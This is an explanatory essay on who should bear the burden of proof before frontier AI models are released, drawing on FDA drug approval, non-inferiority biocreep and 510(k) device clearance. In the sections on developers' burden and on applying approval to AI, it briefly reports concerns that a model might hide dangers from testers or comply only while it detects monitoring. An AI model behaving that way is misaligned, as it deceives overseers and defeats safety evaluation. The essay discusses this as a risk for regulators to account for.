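# Who should carry the burden of proof before new AI capabilities are released

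## What a burden of proof before release consists of

A burden of proof is the duty to supply convincing evidence, and the party that has it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In AI policy, either the developer must show that a new model is safe enough before releasing it, or someone else (a regulator, an outside tester, or a person who suffers harm later) must show that it is not. The choice matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, because tests often don't settle whether those models are safe enough.

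In September 2026, for example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its test results for Claude Mythos 5.1. It had tested whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third scored it 0 out of 4. Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold. It treated Mythos 5.1 as though it did, applied filters and access controls, and judged the remaining catastrophic risk low but not negligible.

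So the doubt led to safeguards but did not stop the release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern a year earlier, when OpenAI and Anthropic each released models with extra protections because their tests gave no definitive evidence of danger but could not rule it out. With the same results, Anthropic would have had to withhold the model if it had needed to prove safety, and could have released it without the filters if someone else had needed to prove danger.

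### The parts of a burden

Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, separate two duties that everyday speech treats as one. The burden of production is the duty to bring some evidence on an issue, and a little is enough. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever decides, which requires much stronger evidence. The standard of proof is "more probable than not" in a civil case and "beyond reasonable doubt" in a criminal one. Suppose a woman accepts an offer and later argues that she was insane at the time. If she brings no evidence of insanity, the judge immediately rules against her on that point. If she does bring some, she wins only if the court finds insanity more probable than not, so she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

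The duty to bring evidence and the duty to persuade can fall on different parties. In a murder trial, the defence must bring some evidence of self-defence, and the prosecution must then persuade the court that the defendant did not act in self-defence. A rule for AI releases could split the duties the same way, requiring an outside critic to bring some evidence that a model is dangerous and the developer to then persuade a regulator that it isn't.

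The party that must produce the evidence usually also pays for it, as when a drug company funds its own clinical trials, but a regulator could instead run the tests and charge the developer a fee. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* notes that a court does not search for facts itself, so the rule on burdens determines which party does. An AI regulator with few engineers is in much the same position.

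The last part is the default, which is what happens if nobody proves anything or the review period runs out. A court must eventually give judgment, but a regulator can fail to decide, in which case the default determines whether the capability is released.

Developers' voluntary assessments often leave some of these parts unassigned. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR could criticise Anthropic's evidence in public, but Anthropic itself decided whether that evidence was good enough.

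### Five arrangements, from lenient to strict

| Arrangement | Who must show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liability after harm | After release, an injured party must show that the model caused the harm | Release, and no compensation |
| Notice with time to object | The developer gives notice and information; the regulator must show grounds for stopping the release | Release when the period ends |
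| Clearance by comparison | The developer must show that the model is close enough to one already on the market | No clearance; the developer must go through full review |
| Approval | The developer must show that the model itself is safe enough, and often that it is beneficial | No release |
| Prohibition until safety is agreed | Whoever wants to lift the ban must show that a whole class of models can be safe | No release, and no way for a single developer to apply |

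The order is approximate because the standard of proof can matter more than the type of arrangement. An approval regime that accepts a short questionnaire is laxer than a notice regime whose regulator has good engineers and uses the notice period to review the release.

Digital technology has mostly been regulated leniently. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) says that legislators worldwide chose to make online services liable only after an actual breach of law, and to reserve advance restrictions for exceptional cases such as nuclear technology and human cloning. It adds that agreement on this approach is breaking down. One possible change is strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was not careless. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports growing support for it, but also that it might not work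 and could curtail open-source AI. *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours approval, argues that liability of any kind is unlikely to make developers take full account of the risk, because the possible harms are too hard to foresee.

Near the strict end, *Taking control* (2023) proposes to prohibit AI development above a threshold of computing power unless the developer gives affirmative evidence of safety. This is a form of approval, since a developer could win permission with its own evidence, but it applies before training rather than before release. The earlier timing matters if a model can do damage inside the company that builds it.

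### When the default decides

A simple rule for any release compares the benefit with the expected loss. Let B be the benefit, p the probability that the release leads to some serious harm, and L the loss if it does. Then release if

B > p × L.

Suppose the benefit of a release is $10 billion and the possible loss is $1 trillion. The expected loss equals the benefit when the probability of the loss, p, is 10 billion / 1 trillion, or 1%. If good tests put p at 0.1%, the expected loss is $1 billion and the release is worthwhile. If they put p at 5%, the expected loss is $50 billion and the release isn't worthwhile.

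Now suppose the tests show only that the probability p is between 0.1% and 5%. A developer could not show that p is below 1%, and an opponent could not show that it is above 1%. The same evidence would therefore keep the model in the laboratory if the developer carried the burden of proof, but allow its release if the opponent did.

Averaging over the range does not avoid this, because the average depends on how likely each value is, which the tests do not establish. If every value from 0.1% to 5% is equally likely, the mean is 2.55% and the rule forbids release. If each doubling of the probability gets equal weight, the mean is about 1.25% and the release narrowly fails. Someone who takes the geometric midpoint, about 0.7%, as a single best guess would release.

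Releasing the model when the true probability is 5% means an expected net loss of $40 billion, while withholding it when the true probability is 0.1% gives up $9 billion. On these numbers, a default of no release risks the smaller loss, and that loss shrinks further if the developer can use a delay to narrow the range. But if the possible loss is $100 billion instead of $1 trillion, the break-even probability is 10%. The whole range is then below break-even, so the release is worthwhile whoever has the burden of proof.

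The same arithmetic shows a limit of liability. A developer that would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion of a $1 trillion loss has no financial reason to count the other $950 billion. If it captures the full $10 billion of benefit, its private break-even probability is 20%, so it would release the model at any probability in the range.

Real decisions rarely have such precise inputs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty, partly because it handles unquantifiable harms badly. That is a good reason to distrust the rule as a way of setting p. This uncertainty also makes wide ranges more common, so the default matters more often.

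### How models change between releases

Developers upgrade their models every few months, though the example so far has treated a release as a single event. The risk can also change when the model does not. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on continual risk estimation, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm and concludes that it depends on data, computing power and conditions of use as well as on the model.

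A new training run produces a new set of weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning adjusts existing weights through further training on a smaller set of examples, and anyone can do it if the developer has published the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that later fine-tuning can weaken the safety protections a model had at release. Tools such as a web browser or access to a company's software let a model act where it could previously only give advice. Longer autonomous runs let it take more steps before a person checks the work.

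Price and access are easy to overlook because changing them doesn't change the model. If each use of a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of contributing to a catastrophe, ten million uses have a total probability of about 1%. A price cut that doubles the number of uses would roughly double that probability, but tests of the model would give the same results.

Anthropic's releases in 2026 include several of these changes. In April the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company released a successor in two versions in June. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards, and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and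 infrastructure providers. The price was $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $50 per million output tokens. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), by November the model was more capable, up to 30% faster than version 5.1 and a fifth cheaper than in June, and biomedical and cybersecurity organisations could apply for the less restricted version through recently expanded programmes.

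### Creeping risk and the choice of baseline

Creeping risk is risk that grows large through steps that are each too small to trigger a full review. Suppose the $10 billion in the earlier example is the benefit of a whole line of models. The first model carries a 0.1% probability of the trillion-dollar harm, and an upgrade requires a new review only if it adds more than 0.2 percentage points. Five upgrades of exactly 0.2 points bring the probability to 1.1%. The expected harm is then $11 billion, which exceeds the benefit, yet no upgrade has triggered a review. Tests may also miss the increase, since 0.2 points is small compared with an uncertainty range of 0.1% to 5%.

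Whether anyone notices depends largely on the baseline a new model is measured against. The baseline can be the model's predecessor, a fixed earlier model, or an absolute limit.

Comparing a new model with its predecessor takes little effort and is often sensible. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the model's *System Card* (2026) noted that it was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already on general release and which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Risk doesn't build up gradually in a case like that, but it can when each model is a little stronger than the last. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the November upgrade did not reach the company's next threshold for biological weapons, but he complained that nobody had said what higher score would have reached it. He wrote that "the frog continues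 to boil," referring to the story of a frog that fails to notice slowly heating water.

Competitors' models are also a moving baseline, and a developer can measure them only badly. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, explain how small increases in risk, each acceptable when compared with rival products, can accumulate across the industry. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially. The comparison still has some merit. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that withholding an open model prevents very little if it offers only what people can already get cheaply elsewhere.

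A fixed baseline shows the accumulated increase. Measured against the first model in the line above, the fifth upgrade adds a full percentage point, well over the trigger. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes one such baseline, the world before modern AI systems (2023-level technology, for instance), and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. But a fixed baseline becomes outdated. After some years it measures how far the whole field has moved, and gives little idea of what holding back one more model would achieve.

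An absolute limit on risk doesn't require comparison with an earlier model. Ziosi and colleagues report that US aviation rules require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight-hours, and that British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. AI has no comparable limits. Catastrophes from AI are rare and depend heavily on context, so their probabilities are hard to estimate, and developers mostly use capability thresholds as a substitute. Even when comparison is the only practical method, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

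### Why developers, and whether they could ever meet the burden

The general argument for placing the burden on developers is that they create the risk and have the information about it. A developer knows how it trained the model, can test versions without safeguards, and decides when to release it, while outsiders see only what the developer chooses to show.

Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, makes a fuller version of the argument in *Shifting the burden of proof*. He objects that some people he has seen testing models assume a model is safe if they find nothing wrong. He argues that moving fast could bring safe AI some years or decades sooner, but could also permanently destroy or disempower humanity. He adds that tests may miss dangerous properties, especially in a model with reasons to hide them, and that independent auditors will have less money, expertise and access than the companies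 they audit. He points to the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes drug companies do the research and wait for its decision.

Wasil's point about missed dangers seems the hardest to answer, because it holds even for someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely. If tests regularly miss dangers, passing them is weak evidence of safety, and a rule that requires only a pass will allow the release of models that nobody understands.

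But the same fact is a problem for his own proposal. If nobody knows how to show that a model is dangerous, nobody knows how to show that it is safe, and a literal demand for proof amounts to a ban on AI development. Under a softer standard, regulators might accept a dossier of thousands of pages that only large companies can afford to write, or proof of some narrow property, such as never producing a racial slur, that has little to do with catastrophic risk. A strict rule could also hold back careful developers while careless ones elsewhere continue. Wasil concedes that there are no concrete answers yet about what evidence would suffice, and he does not put the chance of the United States adopting such a system, or running it well, above 50%.

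"Proof" here usually means evidence that meets a stated standard. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set a maximum acceptable probability for each category of risk and that developers show they stay below it. Its illustrative figures include 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for. The evidence could come from a model's outputs, internal workings or training, and from the company's information security and emergency planning. For internal workings, the paper suggests a demanding test in which the developer would have to tell apart models that behave identically, some of which follow instructions sincerely and some only while they detect monitoring. It acknowledges that, as of 2024, research on model internals had not produced findings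 that could meaningfully strengthen a developer's case for safety.

Engineers call the resulting document a safety case. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, traces the method to industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car manufacturing, and notes its growing role in the safety policies of leading AI developers. Its practical advantage is that reviewers can inspect the reasoning. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot help a novice make a weapon because filters stop the relevant requests. A reviewer can test the filters and reject the claim if they fail.

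The limit the regulator chooses determines whether such a requirement works as a ban. The developer in the earlier example, which put the probability between 0.1% and 5%, could meet a 1% limit by lowering the top of its range from 5% to 1%. To meet a limit of 1 in 100,000, it would have to lower the top to 0.001%, a hundredth of the current bottom, and no current test of a frontier model comes close to that precision.

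## Drug approval in the United States

American drug makers have had to carry the burden of proof before selling a new drug only since 1962. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government inspect medicines and remove them from sale but not block new ones, according to Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024). A 1938 law introduced review before sale, but a company that filed an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could sell its drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. The agency had received 13,000 applications by 1962, according to the FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*.

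Clarke writes in *50 Years Ago* that the thalidomide case ended this arrangement. Doctors abroad widely prescribed thalidomide, a sedative, for morning sickness, and Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, judged the company's data incomplete and refused approval despite its increasing pressure. In 1961 reports began to connect the drug with severe birth defects, and in Europe thousands of babies were born with missing or shortened arms and legs.

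Under the 60-day rule, thalidomide had stayed off the market only because a reviewer objected. In 1962 Congress reversed the default with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. The FDA now had 180 days to evaluate an application, and the drug stayed off the market if the agency reached no decision. For the first time, companies also had to show that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe. They needed "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which the statute defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts. *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (Fourth Circuit, 1972), which quotes this definition, concerned Lutrexin, a drug the FDA had approved in 1952, when companies had to show only that a drug was safe. The 1962 law required the agency to re-evaluate such drugs and let it withdraw any that lacked substantial evidence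 of effectiveness.

### What the company must show, and when

Before testing a new compound on people, a company must give the FDA its safety and manufacturing data and its trial plans. It must show that the drug is reasonably safe to begin studying in humans, according to *New Drug Approval* (2010), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. This standard is much lower than the one for selling a drug. The default is also lenient, since trials can begin after 30 days unless the FDA puts them on hold.

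Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy people. Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in growing numbers of patients. The company then submits a new drug application, in which it must show that the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. If the evidence is inconclusive, the application fails. However, the FDA sometimes makes the case for a drug itself. It rejected the statistical case for Exjade, a drug for patients with too much iron in their blood, but analysed the trial data itself, found that the drug would have worked better than a placebo, and approved it.

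After approval, the company must report harmful side effects, and the FDA can demand more trials, require new warnings or withdraw the drug. The statute, U.S. Congress' *P.L. 75–717* (1938) as amended, allows withdrawal if new information, weighed with the old, leaves the drug "not shown to be safe". The FDA must therefore produce new information but need not prove the drug dangerous. In Prakken and Sartor's terms, the agency has the burden of production and the company still has the burden of persuasion.

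Companies have less reason to gather evidence once they are selling a drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. A developer that released an AI model before finishing its safety tests would have the same weak incentive to finish them.

The standard of proof has changed more than who bears the burden. The FDA used to require two adequate trials as a rule, although since 1997 the law has also allowed one trial with confirmatory evidence, which can include animal studies or results from similar drugs. In February 2026, then-commissioner Martin Makary and Vinay Prasad, another FDA leader, made the single trial the default in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found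 that one had already been the most common number of studies behind an approval since 2017. Patricia Zettler, an expert on FDA law, noted in STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* that critics thought even the earlier use of single trials required too little evidence.

By the usual statistical convention, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance (1 in 40) of passing one trial by luck, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent trials. Confirmatory evidence alongside a single trial makes up part of that gap, but how much depends on its quality. A law that made AI developers prove safety would likewise let a regulator raise or lower the standard of proof later.

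### Changing an approved drug

A company can change a drug after approval without starting the approval process again. The federal regulation *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (eCFR) sorts changes by how much they could affect the drug's quality in ways that matter for safety or effectiveness.

| Potential for harm | Example | What the company must do before selling the changed drug |
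| --- | --- | --- |
| Substantial | A change in chemical synthesis that may alter the impurities | Obtain the FDA's approval |
| Moderate | A new type of container that does not affect quality | Notify the FDA and wait 30 days, then sell unless it objects |
| Moderate, in categories the FDA has singled out | A stronger warning on the label | Notify the FDA, then sell at once |
| Minimal | Replacement equipment of the same design | Assess the effects, and describe the change in the next annual report |

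The default thus depends on the size of the change and on its direction. A company can usually strengthen a warning immediately, but needs approval to weaken one. A company can also propose to the FDA in advance the tests that a certain type of manufacturing change must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, later changes of that type may go into a less demanding tier.

The company initially judges which tier applies. The rule classifies each change by its own potential effect and has no separate trigger for the combined effect of many minor changes. The FDA could still notice that combined effect from the annual reports.

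A new molecule gets no such shortcut, because a small chemical difference can change what a drug does in the body. Even when an application relies partly on other companies' studies, a company cannot add a drug with a different active ingredient as a supplement to the old approval, though it can add a different strength of the same drug. Evidence from similar drugs may support a new molecule's application, and it carries more weight under the single-trial default, but the new molecule still needs its own trial.

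### Off-label use and rare harms

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, but doctors may also prescribe it "off-label", for uses that the FDA has never reviewed. The company does not have to show that the drug is safe or effective for those uses. New drugs can even be judged against off-label treatments. GAO examined 18 drugs that the FDA approved because they were about as good as an existing treatment. For three of them, the application included comparisons with a treatment that the FDA had not approved for the disease.

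Trials also miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of patients). At that rate, a million users would suffer about 1,000 such injuries. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients. The drug system therefore depends on reports of injuries after a drug goes on sale, which work reasonably well when injuries occur one patient at a time but would be little use against a harm that is catastrophic the first time it happens.

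### Biocreep

The drug version of creeping risk is "biocreep", a gradual loss of effectiveness as each new drug is tested only against the last. It can arise because giving seriously ill patients a placebo is unethical when a working treatment exists. Companies instead run non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. Suppose the first antibiotic cures 80% of patients and the margin is 10 percentage points. In a large enough trial, a second drug that cures 71% could pass. A third that cures 62% could then pass against the second, even though it would have failed against the first.

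GAO found evidence from non-inferiority trials in 43 of 175 applications for new molecules that companies submitted from 2002 to 2009. The FDA approved 18 of the 43 on that basis, two-thirds of them for infections, and the most common margin was 10%. Sloppy trials make the two drugs look more alike than they are, for instance when patients skip their pills. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, when 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly passing a drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

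Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of drug trials to estimate how often a chain led to the approval of at least one ineffective or harmful drug. Each chain began with an effective drug that had beaten a placebo. To win approval, each of the ten new drugs that followed had to keep, in its trial, at least half the benefit of the best drug approved so far. The simulation ran 1,000 chains for each set of assumptions.

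Biocreep was rare when each drug's effect stayed constant from trial to trial. Depending on the quality of the new drugs and the size of the trials, between 0% and 6% of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and at most about 1% led to the approval of a harmful one. These rates rose to as much as 16.3% and 4.9% when drugs worked in a shrinking share of enrolled patients, as might happen if people who already have a good treatment stop joining trials. Larger trials also helped prevent these approvals less than they did when drug effects stayed constant.

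Two further variations of the simulation are relevant to product upgrades. In one, companies drew their new drugs from a range centred slightly below the current standard, so the candidates got weaker as the standard did. In one scenario, ineffective drugs were then approved in 23% of chains even with correct statistics, compared with none when the range stayed fixed. In the other variation, the analysis treated the old drug's estimated benefit as exact, and ineffective drugs were approved in up to 48% of chains and harmful ones in up to 36%. In one scenario where the failures were traced, the first trial had tended to overestimate the first drug's benefit, and that error carried into every later comparison. Half of the failing chains approved their first ineffective drug only at the ninth trial or later.

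*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) was more pessimistic, concluding that the risk may be great even when effects stay constant. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the later one set a stricter test. It counted a drug as a failure if the drug lost more than a set part of the standard treatment's benefit. This matters for pneumonia, where a somewhat weaker antibiotic can lead to more deaths.

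Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, simulated each of 174 real trials 10,000 times, using its actual margin and sample size. In the median trial, a new treatment that passed had a 56% chance of being worse than the old one, assuming that 69% of treatments entering such trials are worse. If only half are, an average of 36% of those that pass are worse. "Worse" includes differences too small for any patient to notice, so these figures are better evidence of how weakly the margins filter out worse treatments than of how much harm they let through.

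Actual approvals look better than the simulations. FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010) reports that the auditors found no evidence of biocreep, though 18 approvals over eight years is a small sample. One likely reason is that the FDA tends to use a fixed baseline, keeping the original comparison drug for later trials unless a newer one has proved superior. *A victim of its own progress*, a 2026 paper on migraine drugs, similarly recommends setting the margin partly from the older drug's original placebo trials.

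The simulations suggest that even a careful comparison of a new AI model with the previous one can mislead if the previous model's risk has changed since it was assessed.

### Delayed drugs and avoided harms

The main objection to drug approval is that people die waiting for drugs that could have saved them. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 newsletter article, gives the example of propranolol, a beta blocker for heart conditions. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article cites estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year, and that FDA delays in general caused tens of thousands per decade. It calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard", because officials get the blame for a drug that harms people but not for one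 that arrives late.

Drug reviewers seem to get credit for refusing a harmful drug but not for approving a useful one years sooner. Fifty years after Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, the FDA was still celebrating her decision.

The number of deaths caused by approval delays is harder to establish. The simplest estimate multiplies the length of a delay by the number of deaths the drug would have prevented each year. If a drug would have prevented 2,000 deaths a year and arrives three years late, the estimate is 6,000 deaths. But this assumes that doctors would have adopted the drug at once. Doctors could also prescribe propranolol off-label between 1968 and 1978, so the second delay did not keep it from patients completely.

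The choice of drugs matters even more. Europe had both propranolol and thalidomide first, and an estimate based only on drugs that turned out well will always show that delay did harm. A fair comparison would count both the lives saved and the injuries from every drug that one region approved before the other. It would also have to include the bad drugs that companies never submitted because they expected rejection, which nobody can observe directly.

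The article also quotes a figure of 10 to 15 years from a drug's discovery to its registration, but most of that time is not spent waiting for the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main burden of approval is the experiments that come before the decision. A careful company would run some of them anyway, so regulation adds only the rest. Those additional experiments can be worth running because early results often mislead. The FDA's *22 Case Studies* describes 22 products whose phase II and phase III results diverged, but because the cases were selected, they don't show how often that happens.

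Review can take longer if the regulator is short of staff. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that in November the agency was still recovering from the loss of many staff the year before. Understaffing now delays drugs, whereas under the 1938 rule it would have let more through unexamined. An AI regulator with the power of approval would need enough engineers from the start, or its backlog would block releases even though nobody had voted for a moratorium.

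### Applying approval to frontier AI

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a combination of compulsory testing and a veto based on the results. Each part strengthens the other. Companies test more than they otherwise would because they need to pass, and they try to keep the regulator's trust because their future profits depend on later approvals. Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI lacks several of the conditions that make this work for drugs.

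It is unclear what an AI regulator would approve. A molecule is the same in every pill, so doctors can pool the experience of thousands of patients. But a model changes when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new software, so evidence about one version may not apply to another. A newly trained model might also be so similar to an old one that it should not count as new.

Drug law offers a partial answer, because its categories are also legal inventions. A rule could treat a new training run like a new active ingredient, and sort fine-tuning and new tools into tiers by their potential for harm. That would cover the developer's own changes, but not what other people do with published weights. It also would not cover a model's many uses, since a general-purpose model has no single stated use against which others would count as new.

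Measurement is a more serious difficulty. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong and have good statistics for it. They can define liver damage, for example, count cases and estimate a rate. For AI, many of the worst outcomes have never happened, and there may be some that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, with pre-2008 bank stress tests, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Wasil warned that a model might hide its dangers from testers, which a drug cannot do.

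AI also differs from drugs in when the risk begins. A drug that fails its trials goes unused and does little damage, but an AI model poses a risk even before its release because someone can steal its weights. The paper therefore raises the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, or for the data centres that run them.

Any of these rules would need enforcement. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI has no comparable workforce of inspectors. Large training runs are hard to hide because they use so much computing power, and a small number of big developers would be easier to supervise. Training methods that need less computing power, and laboratories abroad, would weaken both advantages.

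Carpenter and Ezell leave approval open as an option and suggest that governments start with lighter rules, such as registration, reporting of test results and a system for recording incidents, then use what they learn to build standard tests. Drug approval developed this way, and European drug regulation, once laxer than American regulation, became stricter over time instead of starting a race to the bottom. They acknowledge that a catastrophe could occur while regulators are still learning. The United States took 56 years to get from the 1906 Act to the 1962 amendments, and disasters or near-disasters created much of the political pressure.

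Out of Control, a response to a White House adviser's suggestion that advanced models might need to be "proven safe" like drugs, rejects approval even as a long-term goal. It argues that large companies can survive a slow review while start-ups and university laboratories cannot, and that requiring permission for a tool that produces speech may violate the First Amendment. It recommends voluntary testing, shared standards and rapid responses to specific threats instead. The point about large companies is awkward for both sides, because the concentration that the article warns against would also help make approval easier to enforce.

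The article's best argument is that a safety assessment should count delayed benefits as harm, including slower diagnoses, later drug discoveries and weaker cybersecurity. That seems right, and a regulator that ignored those losses would be too strict. The article adds that models often last only 10 to 15 months. A 180-day review, the period in the 1962 law, would equal 40% to 60% of that time. But if every model waited equally long, each one's successor would be late too, so models would keep their full useful lives and users would be about six months behind the frontier. A developer would lose much more if a foreign rival did not have to wait.

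Whether six months is a reasonable delay depends on what the developer can find out in that time. In a six-month drug trial, researchers can count cases of liver damage and narrow the range of possible risk. Carpenter and Ezell found no established indicators for catastrophic harm from AI, and without them a longer review might not reduce the regulator's uncertainty.

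## Clearance by comparison: medical devices and the Boeing 737

A regulator that cannot measure a new product's risk directly can compare the product with one already on sale. The FDA does this with medical devices through a route called 510(k), after a section of the device law. According to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, 98% of the devices that need review before sale take this route. Most of the rest go through full approval, much as new drugs do.

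The route dates from 1976. Until then, devices had generally faced no review before sale, and Congress did not want to pull thousands of them off the market. It let companies sell new devices if they were "substantially equivalent" to those already on sale. Without this route, the maker of a new infusion pump would have had to run trials while its rivals went on selling older pumps that had never been reviewed.

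### How a device gets cleared

The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) sets out the steps:

1. The maker chooses a predicate, the earlier device with which it will compare the new one. The predicate can be a device sold before 28 May 1976, one that the FDA has moved out of the highest risk class, or one that itself went through 510(k).
2. The maker shows that the new device has the same intended use. A different disease or group of patients is acceptable if the comparison can still settle whether the device is safe for them.
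3. The maker compares the technology. If the materials, design, energy source and other features are essentially the same, the device is substantially equivalent.
4. If the technology differs significantly, the maker must show that the device is as safe and effective as one legally on sale, with clinical data if the FDA thinks it necessary. The differences must also not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness".

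Much depends on the last condition. If a new pump differs from the old one only in its plastic casing, the question is still whether it delivers the dose that the nurse sets. But a pump that chooses the dose itself raises a different question, whether it chooses correctly, and regulators cannot answer that by comparing it with the old pump.

The maker must notify the FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling the device, and it cannot sell until the FDA issues an order clearing the device, so the default is no release. If the maker submits too little data, the FDA asks for more. If the FDA denies clearance, the maker can file again with better evidence. A device that has a new intended use or raises different questions automatically falls into the highest risk class. The maker must then seek full approval or, if the device qualifies, use a separate route for novel devices.

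The maker therefore has the burden of proof, but Congress has limited how much evidence the FDA can demand. When the two devices use different technology, the agency may request only the minimum information needed to decide whether they are equivalent, and it must consider the least burdensome way for the maker to supply it. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review the FDA requested from the Institute of Medicine, found that nearly all filings for devices with new technology ended in clearance.

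### Likeness is not safety

Clearance means that a device is about as safe and effective as its predicate. Both the FDA and the Supreme Court have acknowledged that this does not establish that the device is safe. The comparison is less reassuring when little was known about the predicate, which was often the case. When the system began, expert panels sorted types of device into risk classes, but they did not assess the individual devices already on sale. Many later clearances trace back to those devices.

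The FDA defends the route in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, which describes a comprehensive review of safety and performance data, including clinical data where appropriate. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks clearance is just paperwork. But reviewers still use the data to compare the new device with the old one, and even a careful comparison can miss small differences.

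Suppose that 3% of patients with a certain hip implant need a second operation within five years, and that each new model raises the rate by a tenth. The first new model would raise it to 3.3%. A trial would need about 53,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, so no maker would find it before sale. After 15 new models the rate would be 3% × 1.1¹⁵, or about 12.5%, even though each model would have looked equivalent to the one before it.

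### The ASR hip

A real hip implant, the ASR XL, reached about that rate. It was a metal-on-metal implant, in which a metal ball moves inside a metal socket, made by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) used FDA documents to trace its predicates, their predicates, and so on. The chain went back more than five decades and included 95 devices, among them 52 socket components and 15 different heads and sleeves for the ball side of the joint.

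Under the 510(k) route, makers could cite parts of earlier devices as well as whole ones, so each part of a new device could have a precedent even if the combination had none. Some devices cited as predicates had performed poorly enough that surgeons stopped using them. A maker could also cite a device that another company had voluntarily recalled, unless the FDA had formally removed it from the market or a court had ruled against it.

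Metal-on-metal hips were supposed to take this route only temporarily. They belonged to the highest risk class, for which Congress intended full approval, but the 1976 law let such devices use 510(k) until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or issued rules requiring approval. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a schedule for completing these decisions. In December 2012, 19 types of high-risk device could still reach patients through the temporary exception.

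In September 2008, two months after the clearance, Australia's registry of joint replacements reported that patients with the ASR XL needed repeat surgery at a high rate. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. That year the registry for England and Wales put the rate of repeat surgery at about 13% within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. The BMJ reports that debris from the worn metal destroyed soft tissue around the joint and left some patients with long-term disability.

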